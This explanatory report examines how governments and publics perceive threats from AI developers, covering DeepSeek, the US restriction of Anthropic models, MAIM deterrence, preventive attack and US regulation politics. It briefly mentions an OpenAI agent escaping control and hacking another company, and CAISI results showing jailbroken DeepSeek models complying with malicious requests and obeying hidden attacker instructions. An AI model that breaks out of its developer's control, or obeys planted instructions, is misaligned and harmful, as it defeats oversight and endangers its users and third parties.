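Distance protects a country from tanks much better than from software. Someone in Texas can use a model made in Hangzhou within seconds of its release. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine what the model does), anyone can copy them at almost no cost, and the developer can't recall the copies. Size also matters less than it does for armies, because a small team can make a product that millions of people use.

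A small company can copy a model easily, but it still needs a great many chips to run a million copies at once. Those chips are expensive, and governments can restrict them. The few companies that develop frontier AI can have small staffs, but they usually have a lot of computing equipment.

Progress in AI is also hard to observe from outside. Satellites can photograph missile silos and tanks, but a data centre looks much the same whether it is training a dangerous model or serving videos. Rivals often learn what a developer can do only when it releases something. Wendt describes how very distrustful states assume the worst about one another's intentions, and secrecy can lead them to assume the worst about capabilities too. Secrecy can also cause a government to miss a real danger because it doesn't know that a laboratory exists.

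A further reason for alarm is that a small lead might grow quickly. If AI systems help to develop better AI systems, the leading developer has the best help. Suppose two developers start with capability scores of 100 and 110. If both improve by 10% a month, the leader stays 10% ahead forever. Now suppose that better models also speed up research, so that the monthly improvement depends on the current score:

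next month's score = score × (1 + score ÷ 1,000)

The follower now improves by 10% in the first month and the leader by 11%. After six months their scores are about 212 and 258, a gap of 21%. After ten months they are about 613 and 989, a gap of 61%.

The follower reaches each of the leader's scores exactly one month later, but the gap between their scores grows as progress speeds up. A government that hears a rival is "only a month behind" may be reassured or horrified, depending on how much it thinks a month will matter. These numbers are invented, and shortages of chips, electricity or data could stop such growth long before the gap became decisive. The follower might also copy the leader's methods and catch up.

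Finally, an AI developer could cause a disaster by accident, so its good intentions are less reassuring than a foreign army's.

### A small laboratory and a large army

Singer's formula leaves out both accidents and the size of the possible loss. A version that includes them is

expected deaths = P(attack) × P(success) × deaths from the attack + P(accident) × deaths from the accident

P(attack) replaces intent. P(success) and the number of deaths together replace capability. Suppose an official compares a hostile neighbour's army of 500,000 soldiers with a distant AI laboratory that has 200 employees and no wish to harm anyone. The estimates below are invented and cover the next ten years.

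| | Army | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a deliberate attack | 2% | 0 |
| Chance that the attack succeeds | 50% | – |
| Deaths if it succeeds | 1 million | – |
| Chance of a catastrophic accident | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Deaths in the accident | – | 8 billion |
| Expected deaths | 10,000 | 80,000 |

The laboratory poses no threat under Singer's original formula, but under the extended one it is eight times as threatening as the army, even though the official is 99.999% sure that the laboratory will cause no catastrophe.

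The ranking depends almost entirely on the guessed chance of an accident. If that chance is 1 in a million instead of 1 in 100,000, the laboratory's expected deaths fall to 8,000 and the army ranks as the greater danger. The two are equal at 1 in 800,000. No one has records of past AI catastrophes that could help distinguish such small probabilities, so two careful officials could reach opposite conclusions even if both did the arithmetic correctly. If Ruth, the invented nurse, applied her 5% chance of extinction to this one laboratory, its expected deaths would be 400 million, far more than the army's.

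The result also depends on whose deaths the official counts. Suppose the official's country has 50 million people, and all the army's victims would be among them. If the official ignores foreigners, the laboratory's expected deaths at 1 in 100,000 drop from 80,000 to 500, and the army becomes 20 times as threatening as the laboratory. The laboratory would rank higher only if the chance of an accident exceeded 1 in 5,000. People who accept the same probabilities can therefore rank the army and the laboratory differently, depending on whether they are thinking about humanity's survival or a state's.

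A sceptic can object that the method lets anyone win an argument by imagining a large enough disaster. If a campaigner claims that a village chemistry club has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending the world, the formula ranks the club above the army too. This objection is a good reason to require a plausible account of how a disaster would happen before assigning it a probability. It is a weaker reason to ignore AI laboratories, since they have already lost control of agents on a small scale, as OpenAI did in July 2026. But an agent hacking another company is very far from everyone dying, and the formula provides no way to estimate how likely one is to lead to the other.

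### DeepSeek and the alarm in Washington

DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund in 2023 and had roughly 200 employees when it released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, and it came close to OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and coding. DeepSeek published the weights for anyone to download. It had reported spending only about $5.6 million on the final training run of V3, R1's base model. That figure left out earlier research and experiments, but many readers took it as the full cost of developing a frontier model.

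On 27 January the American chip company Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value, as investors wondered whether AI would need so many of its chips. That day Donald Trump spoke of DeepSeek as a competitor rather than an enemy, calling it a wake-up call for American industry but adding that cheaper AI could be a good thing.

Other officials treated DeepSeek as a security risk. The US Navy told its personnel not to use the company's models, Texas banned the app from state government devices, and members of Congress proposed a similar ban for federal devices. Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea also restricted the app within weeks. Most of these measures were meant to protect data, because the app sent users' information to servers in China, where the government could demand it. Officials who feared for their state's survival would probably have done more than restrict an app.

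The strongest language came in April 2025, when the House of Representatives' select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party called DeepSeek a profound threat to American security in its report *DeepSeek Unmasked*. The committee accused the company of passing Americans' data to China, slanting answers to suit the Party and very probably copying American models by training on their output. The committee exists to look for dangers from China, so it was unlikely to conclude that DeepSeek posed little danger. But anyone can check its complaints about censorship by asking the chatbot about Taiwan.

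Soon after DeepSeek released R1, Dario Amodei, whose company competes with DeepSeek, wrote that if export controls kept China from getting millions of advanced chips, only the United States and its allies might have the most powerful models for a time. He added that they might turn this temporary lead into a lasting one because AI can help make better AI. He said he was concerned about the authoritarian government that DeepSeek's researchers answered to, and did not see the researchers themselves as adversaries.

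Later tests suggested that Washington had overestimated DeepSeek's capability but had reason to worry about its security. In autumn 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Despite DeepSeek's reputation for being cheap, one American model cost 35% less to run, on average, for similar performance.

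When CAISI's testers used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely to obey hidden instructions from an attacker. These weaknesses endanger DeepSeek's customers and the victims of criminals who use its models, but they don't show that China's government had a weapon in DeepSeek. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American technology, so an independent repeat of the tests would be useful. CAISI tested models, so its results don't show what DeepSeek does with the data from its app.

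The tests came eight months after R1, and American models had improved in the meantime, so the results do not prove that the first alarm was foolish. Chinese developers have since come closer to American ones in some areas that matter for security, including the exploitation of software flaws, where GLM-5.3 reportedly performed nearly as well as Mythos. Officials who saw DeepSeek as a sign of what Chinese companies would soon achieve were closer to the truth than those who feared R1 itself.

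Of the general explanations, identity fits the reaction to DeepSeek best. Officials objected above all to where the data went and which government stood behind the company. The theory that feeling powerful makes people see more threats fits less well. In one of Pomeroy's supplementary experiments, Americans saw more threats after reading that US power had grown over the previous ten years than after reading that it had declined. But R1 alarmed Washington by suggesting that America's lead had shrunk. This reaction is closer to the older idea, found in several of the theories Miguel reviews, that a dominant state feels most threatened when a rival is closing the gap.

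Concern about R1's Chinese origin may also have drawn attention away from the fact that anyone could download the model and remove its safeguards. An American company that published equally capable weights would create much the same risk of misuse, and banning DeepSeek's app does nothing to reduce that risk.

### American developers seen from abroad

To a civil servant in Copenhagen or Seoul, the distant company with alarming power is American. Until June 2026, many foreign governments thought of Anthropic and OpenAI mainly as suppliers. That month, the US export control directive led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Who controls access to AI?* (2026), from the South Korean newspaper Dong-Ilbo, reports that Fable 5 had been available for only three days and that the American letter warned of foreign actors, particularly groups linked to China, using the model to obtain sensitive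 information. But the restriction also covered citizens of allied countries.

The fear that followed was about losing access, which fits Singer's formula poorly. A supplier can harm a customer by cutting off access, even if nobody in Seoul expected Anthropic to attack South Korea, and the harm grows with the customer's reliance on the supplier. Dagens' *Europe's AI dream hits a US roadblock* reports that the Danish government expects AI to free at least 50 million working hours in the public sector by 2035, the equivalent of about 30,000 full-time jobs. If Denmark cut those jobs and then lost the software, its hospitals and benefits offices could not quickly rehire 30,000 people.

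Jan Damsgaard, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, called the American ability to cut off access "a threat to Europe". Denmark's digitalisation minister, Christina Egelund, said the country had "rather naively" bought into platforms it did not control. According to The Dong-A Ilbo, the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe drew a similar lesson, and the European Commission cited the shutdown as a reason Europe needs more technological sovereignty, meaning the ability to run essential technology without another country's permission.

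Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, wrote to the European Commission that a market of 450 million people had lost access to the newest technology overnight. He proposed attracting Anthropic's headquarters to the EU, according to The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe*. The proposal has little chance of success, but he would not have made it if he thought the company was the danger. Like Americans looking at DeepSeek, he was worried about the government with power over the company.

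Wendt's argument about friendship does not explain this reaction well. The United States is an ally of Denmark and South Korea, and a friend's strength is supposed to be reassuring. Some Europeans may now doubt the friendship, but even someone who trusts Washington completely can worry about a single switch that officials there can flip by mistake, or for reasons that have nothing to do with Europe.

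South Koreans had seen something similar in 2019, when the United States put the Chinese company Huawei on an export control list and firms in allied countries had to stop supplying it. The Dong-A Ilbo observes that this time South Korea itself could be the target. The newspaper recommends building domestic models for defence and government, spreading work across several suppliers, and becoming indispensable to others. Its example of an indispensable company is ASML, the Dutch firm that alone makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Nam (2026), in *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*, reports calls for South Korea to use its place in the chip supply chain as leverage.

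Many of the people who sounded the alarm would benefit from a response to it. Sung Kim, chief executive of the South Korean AI company Upstage, said AI had become "a strategic national asset" and that the country should become as self-reliant as it could. Upstage was then one of four companies left in a government competition for national AI champions, which offered computing resources as part of its support, according to Business Standard's *Restrictions on Anthropic underscore need for sovereign AI*. Kim's warning may be correct, but it also promoted his company's work. These statements come from officials, executives and commentators, so they don't show how worried ordinary Danes or Koreans were.

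Chinese models offer foreign customers another way to avoid depending on their current suppliers. A European company can download one, run it on its own computers and adapt it with its own data. Nobody in Beijing can switch off that copy, so The Decoder seems to go too far when it argues that this only replaces one dependency with another. The company would still depend on Chinese developers for newer versions, and it would have to supply better safeguards than CAISI found in DeepSeek's models. Officials in Washington can therefore see a downloaded Chinese model as a security risk even when a European company values it as insurance against losing access.

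Calling the dependence existential would be an exaggeration for now. The shutdown was temporary, and European governments had worked without Fable 5 the week before. The danger would grow if armies, hospitals and tax offices came to depend on one foreign model with no substitute. The supplier's government could then influence a state's decisions just by hinting at another directive, without threatening the state's territory.

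### Small actors that alarm nobody

Most small companies and distant countries frighten no one, and the cases above stand out because they are exceptions. A fair test of any explanation must also include the small actors that people ignore.

Most small or distant developers cause little alarm because their models aren't capable enough. A company far behind the frontier adds little to what criminals or hostile states can already do with existing tools. Upstage wants to make advanced models, but the US government has shown no sign of fearing it. The French developer Mistral has published downloadable models since 2023 without causing anything like the alarm over DeepSeek. Both companies come from allied countries, which fits Wendt's argument, but neither has released a model that was unexpectedly close to the frontier, as DeepSeek's R1 was. We therefore can't tell from these cases how much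 of the calm is due to friendship and how much to weaker products.

Attention also depends on surprise. DeepSeek had improved steadily and released capable models before January 2025, including V3 only weeks earlier, but few people outside the industry had noticed. It became famous within a week when R1 reached the top of the app charts, share prices fell and officials had to comment.

An actor that governments ignore may still be dangerous. A criminal group that strips the safeguards from a downloaded model may be more dangerous than the company that made it, but Congress can't name an unknown group in a bill. Governments can even overlook the danger from a large army next door. Savickas recalls that Kuwait's leaders in 1990 thought Iraq might seize a disputed strip of land at worst, but Iraq then occupied the whole country.

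## Could fear of a rival's AI project lead to sabotage or war?

In the early 1960s, American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme before it could produce a bomb. They held back, and China tested its first weapon in 1964. Some strategists expect governments to face a similar choice about a rival's AI project.

People who fear a rival's AI project are mostly thinking of two levels of capability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that does most intellectual tasks at least as well as skilled people, and superintelligence means AI that far surpasses people at nearly all of them. An attack to stop a rival from reaching either level would be preventive, meaning that it aims to remove a danger before it has fully developed.

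### The argument for acting early

The case for a preventive attack on an AI project has four premises:

1. Advanced AI could give one state a decisive advantage over all the others.
2. The advantage could arrive too quickly for anyone else to catch up.
3. Rivals can see it coming.
4. Stopping the project early would cost them less than facing the finished AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a detailed case for all four. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They distinguish two degrees of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals with new weapons, but the rivals' nuclear arsenals would still limit what it dared to do. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would be free of even that limit, perhaps because its AI could locate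 every enemy submarine and missile launcher.

To show how fast this might happen, they imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. With 10,000 copies, its owner would have the equivalent of a million researchers. The need for chips and experiments would slow their work, but even a tenfold speed-up overall would produce a decade of progress in a year.

A government that accepts the premises can compare the cost of an attack with its expected benefit:

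benefit = P(project leads to domination) × P(attack stops it) × harm of domination

As an invented example, suppose a government's advisers score the harm of a rival's domination at 1,000 and the harm from attacking the rival's AI project at 60. They see a 20% chance that the project will lead to domination and a 50% chance that an attack would stop it. The expected benefit of attacking is then 100 (1,000 × 20% × 50%), so attacking looks worthwhile. If they expect the rival to protect the project better next year, reducing an attack's chance of success to 20%, the expected benefit will fall to 40 and attacking will no longer look worthwhile. They therefore feel pressure to act now, even if the rival has threatened nobody. An attack that only delayed the project would bring a smaller benefit.

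### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and his co-authors think this pressure could keep the peace. During the Cold War, neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without expecting its own destruction, a situation known as mutual assured destruction. They propose a counterpart, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that bids for AI dominance must expect its rivals to disable the project before it is finished.

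On this view, rivals have a reason to intervene whether the project goes well or badly. If the state developing a superintelligence keeps control of it, that state can dominate them. If it loses control, everyone is in danger, including people in countries that took no part in the race. A government could therefore attack to protect its own independence, humanity's survival or both.

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers, because large AI projects are hard to hide and hard to defend. It requires only a shared understanding of the situation, not a treaty. They expect the standoff to be temporary and hope that states will use the time to agree on inspections.

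Game theory offers some support for the hope of cooperation. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models several versions of the race to find what each side would most likely do. Cooperation to keep the technology from spreading may become possible once the model includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse. This result follows from payoffs that the modeller chose, and the model can't show whether real governments face them.

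MAIM also asks more of governments than nuclear deterrence did. A nuclear launch is a distinct event that radar and satellites can detect, whereas a government applying MAIM has to judge unfinished research. For the threat to keep the peace, both sides must get several things right:

- The state with the leading project must believe that its rivals can detect and stop a bid for dominance, and that they would do it.
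- The rivals must be able to tell such a bid from a data centre that answers customers' questions.
- Both must recognise an act of sabotage as a limited response to one project, so that the victim doesn't mistake it for the start of a war.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that this will take deliberate effort. They want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate, to build large data centres far from cities, and to open them to inspection, possibly by AI systems that report only whether a site is following the rules. They also want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. If MAIM depends on these measures, it is more a proposal than a description of the present.

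Trump's promise to keep America's lead in AI suggests that rivals have not deterred him. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that rivals would act only when a project came close to superintelligence. That may be true, but it makes their claim that deterrence already exists very hard to test.

### Can rivals see the danger in time?

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that a project's security must be strong enough to keep its technology from criminals and terrorists, yet weak enough for rival states to observe the project and interfere with it. They think projects are probably highly visible and vulnerable at present, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but this could change.

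Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in a world that relies on threats of sabotage, and the risk of losing control of AI as medium. They rate the risk of losing control as high under both light regulation and an American national project to build advanced AI first. These ratings are their own judgements, and both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier development.

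Even a good intelligence service would raise many false alarms if dangerous projects were rare. Suppose 1,000 data centres each run a large AI project, and 50 of these projects are bids for dominance. Spies who recognise 90% of the dangerous projects and wrongly suspect 10% of the rest would report 45 dangerous projects and 95 harmless ones. About two-thirds of their reports would be wrong, and a government that acted on all of them would mostly attack ordinary businesses.

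Governments would also have to decide how much AI progress by a rival they would tolerate. The political scientist Karl Mueller discusses such red lines in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. A precise red line makes a threat more credible, but it also lets the rival see how close it can safely come. A vague one may keep the rival further away, and leaders like vague lines because they can back down more easily. The choice is especially hard with AI because models often improve in many small steps, and no single step may seem worth a war.

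Mueller adds that a threat to retaliate works badly against an attacker who expects to stay anonymous. The victim may also mistake a technical fault for sabotage by a rival.

Miles Brundage, another contributor, proposes that states agree on safety and security standards before anyone threatens force. A government that responded to a breach of a known standard would be more predictable than one that acted on its own fears. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that such agreements are hard to check because military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors could learn a great deal about a country's military and economic secrets.

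Other critics would rely less on threats of attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also urges the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, and to put avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race or slowing it down.

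This advice conflicts with MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. In the earlier example, better protection would have prevented the attack by cutting its benefit from 100 to 40, below its cost. But a rival that saw the protection being built would have had a reason to attack before it was finished. Resilience is therefore safest if a country builds it early, before its rivals think a decisive breakthrough is near.

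### Attacking a nuclear power

The United States and China lead in AI, and both have nuclear weapons. Suppose an attack on the other's project carried a 2% chance of nuclear war, and the advisers in the example scored the harm from such a war at 5,000. This risk would add 100 to the attack's expected harm, raising it from 60 to 160. The attack would no longer be worthwhile, because its benefit is only 100.

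In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something "ostensibly harmless". But they think leaders might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself at great speed. A race could also make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

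Chinese leaders might not want to stop an American project. Mueller suggests that they could let American companies reach AGI first, copy the results and try to put them to better use. They would need spies for that plan, and an attack would hinder it.

RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash have studied the question most directly. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* sets out the conditions that make a preventive attack more or less tempting. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's.

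One possible reason is that the owner of the only AGI would be strong and would know what it stood to lose, while a state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to act on a guess, against an opponent about to become stronger. If the finding is right, MAIM mainly addresses the less likely kind of attack, since it relies on trailing states to threaten the leader.

### Would the advantage be decisive?

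States have no need to attack a rival's AI project if its military benefits will be modest. The political scientist James Fearon argues in the RAND and Perry World House collection that AGI is unlikely to free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. An attacker trying to destroy a rival's whole arsenal in one strike would need an enormous number of things to go right the first time, with no realistic rehearsal. The rival could guard against such a strike with decoys, random movements and systems cut off from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means.

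New weapons also take time to build and adopt. An AGI might design an excellent drone, but people would still have to build the factories, and armies would have to learn to use it. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* adds that opponents adapt during a war, so even a perfect intelligence would win few easy victories. On this view, the first country to reach AGI would gain less than its leaders hoped or its rivals feared.

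Fearon concludes that the prospect of AGI doesn't justify panic, an intensive arms race or a pre-emptive attack. He worries more that AGI would help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons.

Fearon makes a strong case that one nuclear power could not safely invade another. His argument is less reassuring for countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor a reliable ally with them. He also writes that he has no considered view on AI systems that act on their own, so his argument does not address half of the case for MAIM, the risk that a rival loses control of its AI and endangers everyone.

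Fearon is also sceptical about planning for superintelligence, because he doubts anyone can usefully define something we can't yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They note that people could not have conceived of viruses before modern medicine, but biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. The objection is fair, though it gives no reason to think any particular danger is likely.

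Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* criticises a book in which Schmidt, Henry Kissinger and Craig Mundie assume that AGI will be decisive. It argues that they contradict themselves by calling AI both a key determinant of world order and a great risk to its creators. But a technology may be powerful enough to reorder the world and still be dangerous to whoever builds it.

### Attacking a capability that does not exist

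Even if Fearon is right about AGI, a war over it could still break out, because governments act on what they believe. *The AI That Wasn't There*, a 2020 essay in the Texas National Security Review, is about the danger that a state may act against an AI capability that does not exist. Mueller similarly writes that leaders' beliefs and expectations about AGI matter more for deterrence than how close it really is.

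In the earlier example, the advisers thought the rival's project had a 20% chance of leading to domination. If the real chance was 5%, the true benefit of an attack was 25, far below its harm of 60. They would have started a conflict by mistake, even though they reasoned correctly from what they believed.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a precedent from outside AI. The United States and its allies justified it largely by the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but investigators later found no stockpiles. United Nations inspectors had spent years in Iraq before the invasion, whereas no foreign inspectors work inside the leading AI laboratories, and outsiders would struggle to judge an unreleased model.

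Companies can add to the confusion by exaggerating their progress. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, tells investors that it will have superintelligence within a year, although its latest model has disappointed its own engineers. American investors may discount the claim as salesmanship. Chinese intelligence officers have to decide whether to do the same, and wrongly dismissing the claim could harm China much more than a bad investment would harm an investor.

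Military planners can misjudge each other in a similar way. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that AI may change how states perceive the balance of power, which could lead to unintended escalation.

Sarah Kreps argues in the collection that the greatest danger comes from a long period before AGI in which nobody knows what anyone else has. She thinks faster, more transparent progress could therefore be safer. Brundage disagrees about speed because he thinks companies and countries in a hurry cut corners on safety. Most of the benefit Kreps describes seems to come from transparency, which doesn't require a race. A fast race may even reduce transparency, since competitors have more reason to keep secrets when the lead changes from week to week.

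### Leaders who think it is science fiction

False beliefs can also make leaders too calm. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, because it is still theoretical and they have no experience of it. Their disbelief makes a preventive war less likely, but the same leaders are likely to underrate the danger of losing control of AI.

Rendall and colleagues argue that because there has been no nuclear war so far, governments behave as if deterrence will work forever, and that early success in controlling AI might make governments complacent in the same way. They recommend that the United States work on AI safety both alone and with China, and avoid provoking a race. They say China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence, but might start if it thinks the United States is.

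Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, discusses RAND's work on preventive attack and describes a dilemma for anyone who advises governments. Telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to strike, but not telling them seems crazy.

Leaders can also expect AI to decide which country dominates but see no risk of losing control of it, which gives them the strongest reason to race and little reason to slow down. Donald Trump has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, but Rendall and colleagues also quote him as writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

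Leaders who believe that AI could escape human control may still race to build it. Before the first atomic test, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. They fear that, rather than fall behind, officials in an AI race might accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control, which is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit.

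Believing that humans could lose control of AI does not always make leaders more peaceful. A leader who thinks a rival's AI could kill everyone has a reason to propose joint safety rules, but also a reason to sabotage the project.

### Do officials reason this way?

The most direct evidence comes from exercises in which people play officials. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise in which participants advised the US president. They first read intelligence reports that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company said it had passed a threshold it considered AGI and asked for government support.

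Participants in these exercises who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever got it first recommended a more aggressive response. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or hold back China's. Those who stressed safety were more willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

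The strategy game Intelligence Rising has produced more warlike results. Its developers report in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) that governments in the game that believe they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. The developers have become more concerned about this over time. They also found that technology companies tended to stress safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally, which would make a company's assurances to a foreign power harder to believe.

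The game seems to conflict with RAND's finding that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly, but doesn't disprove it. Players' attacks cause no real deaths and players don't answer to voters, so they may be quicker to use force than real leaders. The designers also choose the crisis. Both exercises are better evidence of how people reason once they believe a decisive advantage is near than of how many officials believe this.

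In March 2025 RAND's Jim Mitre told the Senate Armed Services Committee that AGI might suddenly produce a "decisive wonder weapon", bringing a large first-mover advantage, according to The Washington Times (2025). Later that year Mitre helped edit the collection in which Fearon argues that such a weapon is too unlikely to justify a pre-emptive attack.

*AI and International Security* (Laird, 2026) describes an OpenAI paper that drew on interviews with former defence secretaries and national security advisers. Its main argument is that AI will affect international security most by changing the foundations of national power, rather than through autonomous weapons or cyber operations. If that is right, rivals may have years to respond and less reason for a sudden strike. OpenAI would benefit if governments saw its work that way, and the people its staff interviewed may not all agree with the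 paper's argument.

Participants in the RAND exercise wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether a claimed AGI would bring a lasting advantage. That would be a difficult task for CAISI, the small centre that tests frontier models for the American government.

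## How do perceptions of danger shape policy?

Fear of an AI developer can lead a government to regulate or sabotage it. A government may act because voters or its own officials are worried. The way officials describe the danger affects which measures seem sensible.

### What people want from regulation

Gallup found that 97% of Americans favoured rules on AI safety and security, but they disagreed about who should write them. In the survey, 54% chose the government and 53% chose companies working together, so at least 7% chose both. Only 16% would let each company write its own.

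In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a conjoint experiment, run in December 2025, on which kinds of regulation people prefer. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between hypothetical options that differ in several features, and researchers use these choices to estimate how much each feature matters. The participants were 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country.

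Each option was a proposal for regulating AI. It aimed either to promote innovation or to ensure safety, put either governments or technology companies in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally. Ruth, the invented nurse, might see a national safety law beside an international agreement among companies to promote innovation. She would pick one and rate both from 1 to 7. She would do this for AI in the workplace, in policing and in war, each time after reading about the benefits and risks of that use.

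Participants cared most about a proposal's aim, and were 12 percentage points more likely to choose one that aimed at safety rather than innovation. They also preferred governments to companies and international rules to national ones, but these preferences were only about a quarter as strong.

A 12-point gap means that people chose about 56% of the safety proposals they saw and 44% of the innovation proposals. If the researchers combined the features at random, half the pairs had the same aim on both sides, and in those pairs the aim could not affect the choice. Safety must therefore have won about 62% of the pairs in which the aims differed:

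share of safety proposals chosen ≈ ½ × 50% + ½ × 62% = 56%

That is a clear majority, but well below the nine in ten who support safety rules in some polls. Some participants probably cared more about another feature, and some may have clicked at random, which pulls any result towards 50%.

The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and modest in India. Chinese participants also leaned toward safety, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.072), so the preference may be real but small. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in India and China may care more about economic growth from technology. Chinese participants' support for regulating AI was nonetheless among the highest of the seven countries.

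Elites also put less weight on safety. Lundgren and Tallberg defined elites as participants with a high level of education, a high income and a managerial or professional job. Officials and legislators mostly come from this group, which may help explain why governments do less about safety than the public wants. But elites favoured government authority over company authority more strongly than other people did, so their preferences can't explain why a government would let companies regulate themselves.

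People who considered AI risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally had a stronger preference for safety, while left-wing and right-wing participants had similar preferences. Because the researchers could randomly assign the proposals but not participants' fears, this part of the study shows only that fear and a preference for safety are correlated. They asked about work, policing and war rather than about a system that escapes its developer.

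Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American policy, which stresses innovation and companies' own judgement, fits public preferences worst, including Americans' own. They think the European Union's approach fits best. However, participants rated even the less popular kinds of regulation above the middle of the scale, so a government can adopt a weak measure and still claim, with some justification, that most people support it.

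### Why the United States has no federal law

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of Americans said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Given four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that in July 80% supported letting the federal government block a risky system.

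In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in early October, 57% of registered voters said the Trump administration had not taken AI's risks seriously enough or at all, and 54% said the same of Congress, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. By early December, Congress had still not passed a law on the safety of frontier models.

Part of the reason is that few voters consider AI a top issue. Only 6% of voters in The Argument's early summer poll named it among their two most important issues, so a member of Congress could ignore the other 94%'s views on AI at little risk.

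Party control also mattered. Republicans led the House, and both Donald Trump and Speaker Mike Johnson resisted quick legislation, even though 61% of Republican voters supported stricter government regulation (compared with 80% of Democrats). But only a third of Republicans said the administration had not taken the risks seriously enough, so Trump had little reason to change course.

Lobbying is harder to assess because companies often try to shape a law rather than prevent it. Anthropic's draft bill, which it promoted privately in Congress, would require outside evaluators to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. But according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would also stop every other federal agency from suspending a model. The public is suspicious of such proposals. In the Verasight survey, 43% thought that rules drafted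 by the industry were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

Industry opposition can't be the whole explanation, however. Congress had not passed disclosure, transparency or outside audit measures either, though Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said in September that both large developers and safety advocates already supported them.

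Much of the delay came from procedure. In June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the draft might have had to go through eight House committees, so the two legislators split it up. Eleven of the resulting bills cleared the Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The rules for frontier models went to a different committee. The House then left Washington until after the midterm elections on 3 November.

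Obernolte and Trahan's draft was also disputed because it included a three-year override of state rules on how companies build models. California, New York and Illinois already have frontier safety laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed but thought the override made it worse than no law. Concern about AI has led some states to pass binding rules, which have made it harder to agree on a federal law.

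### What changed around the midterms

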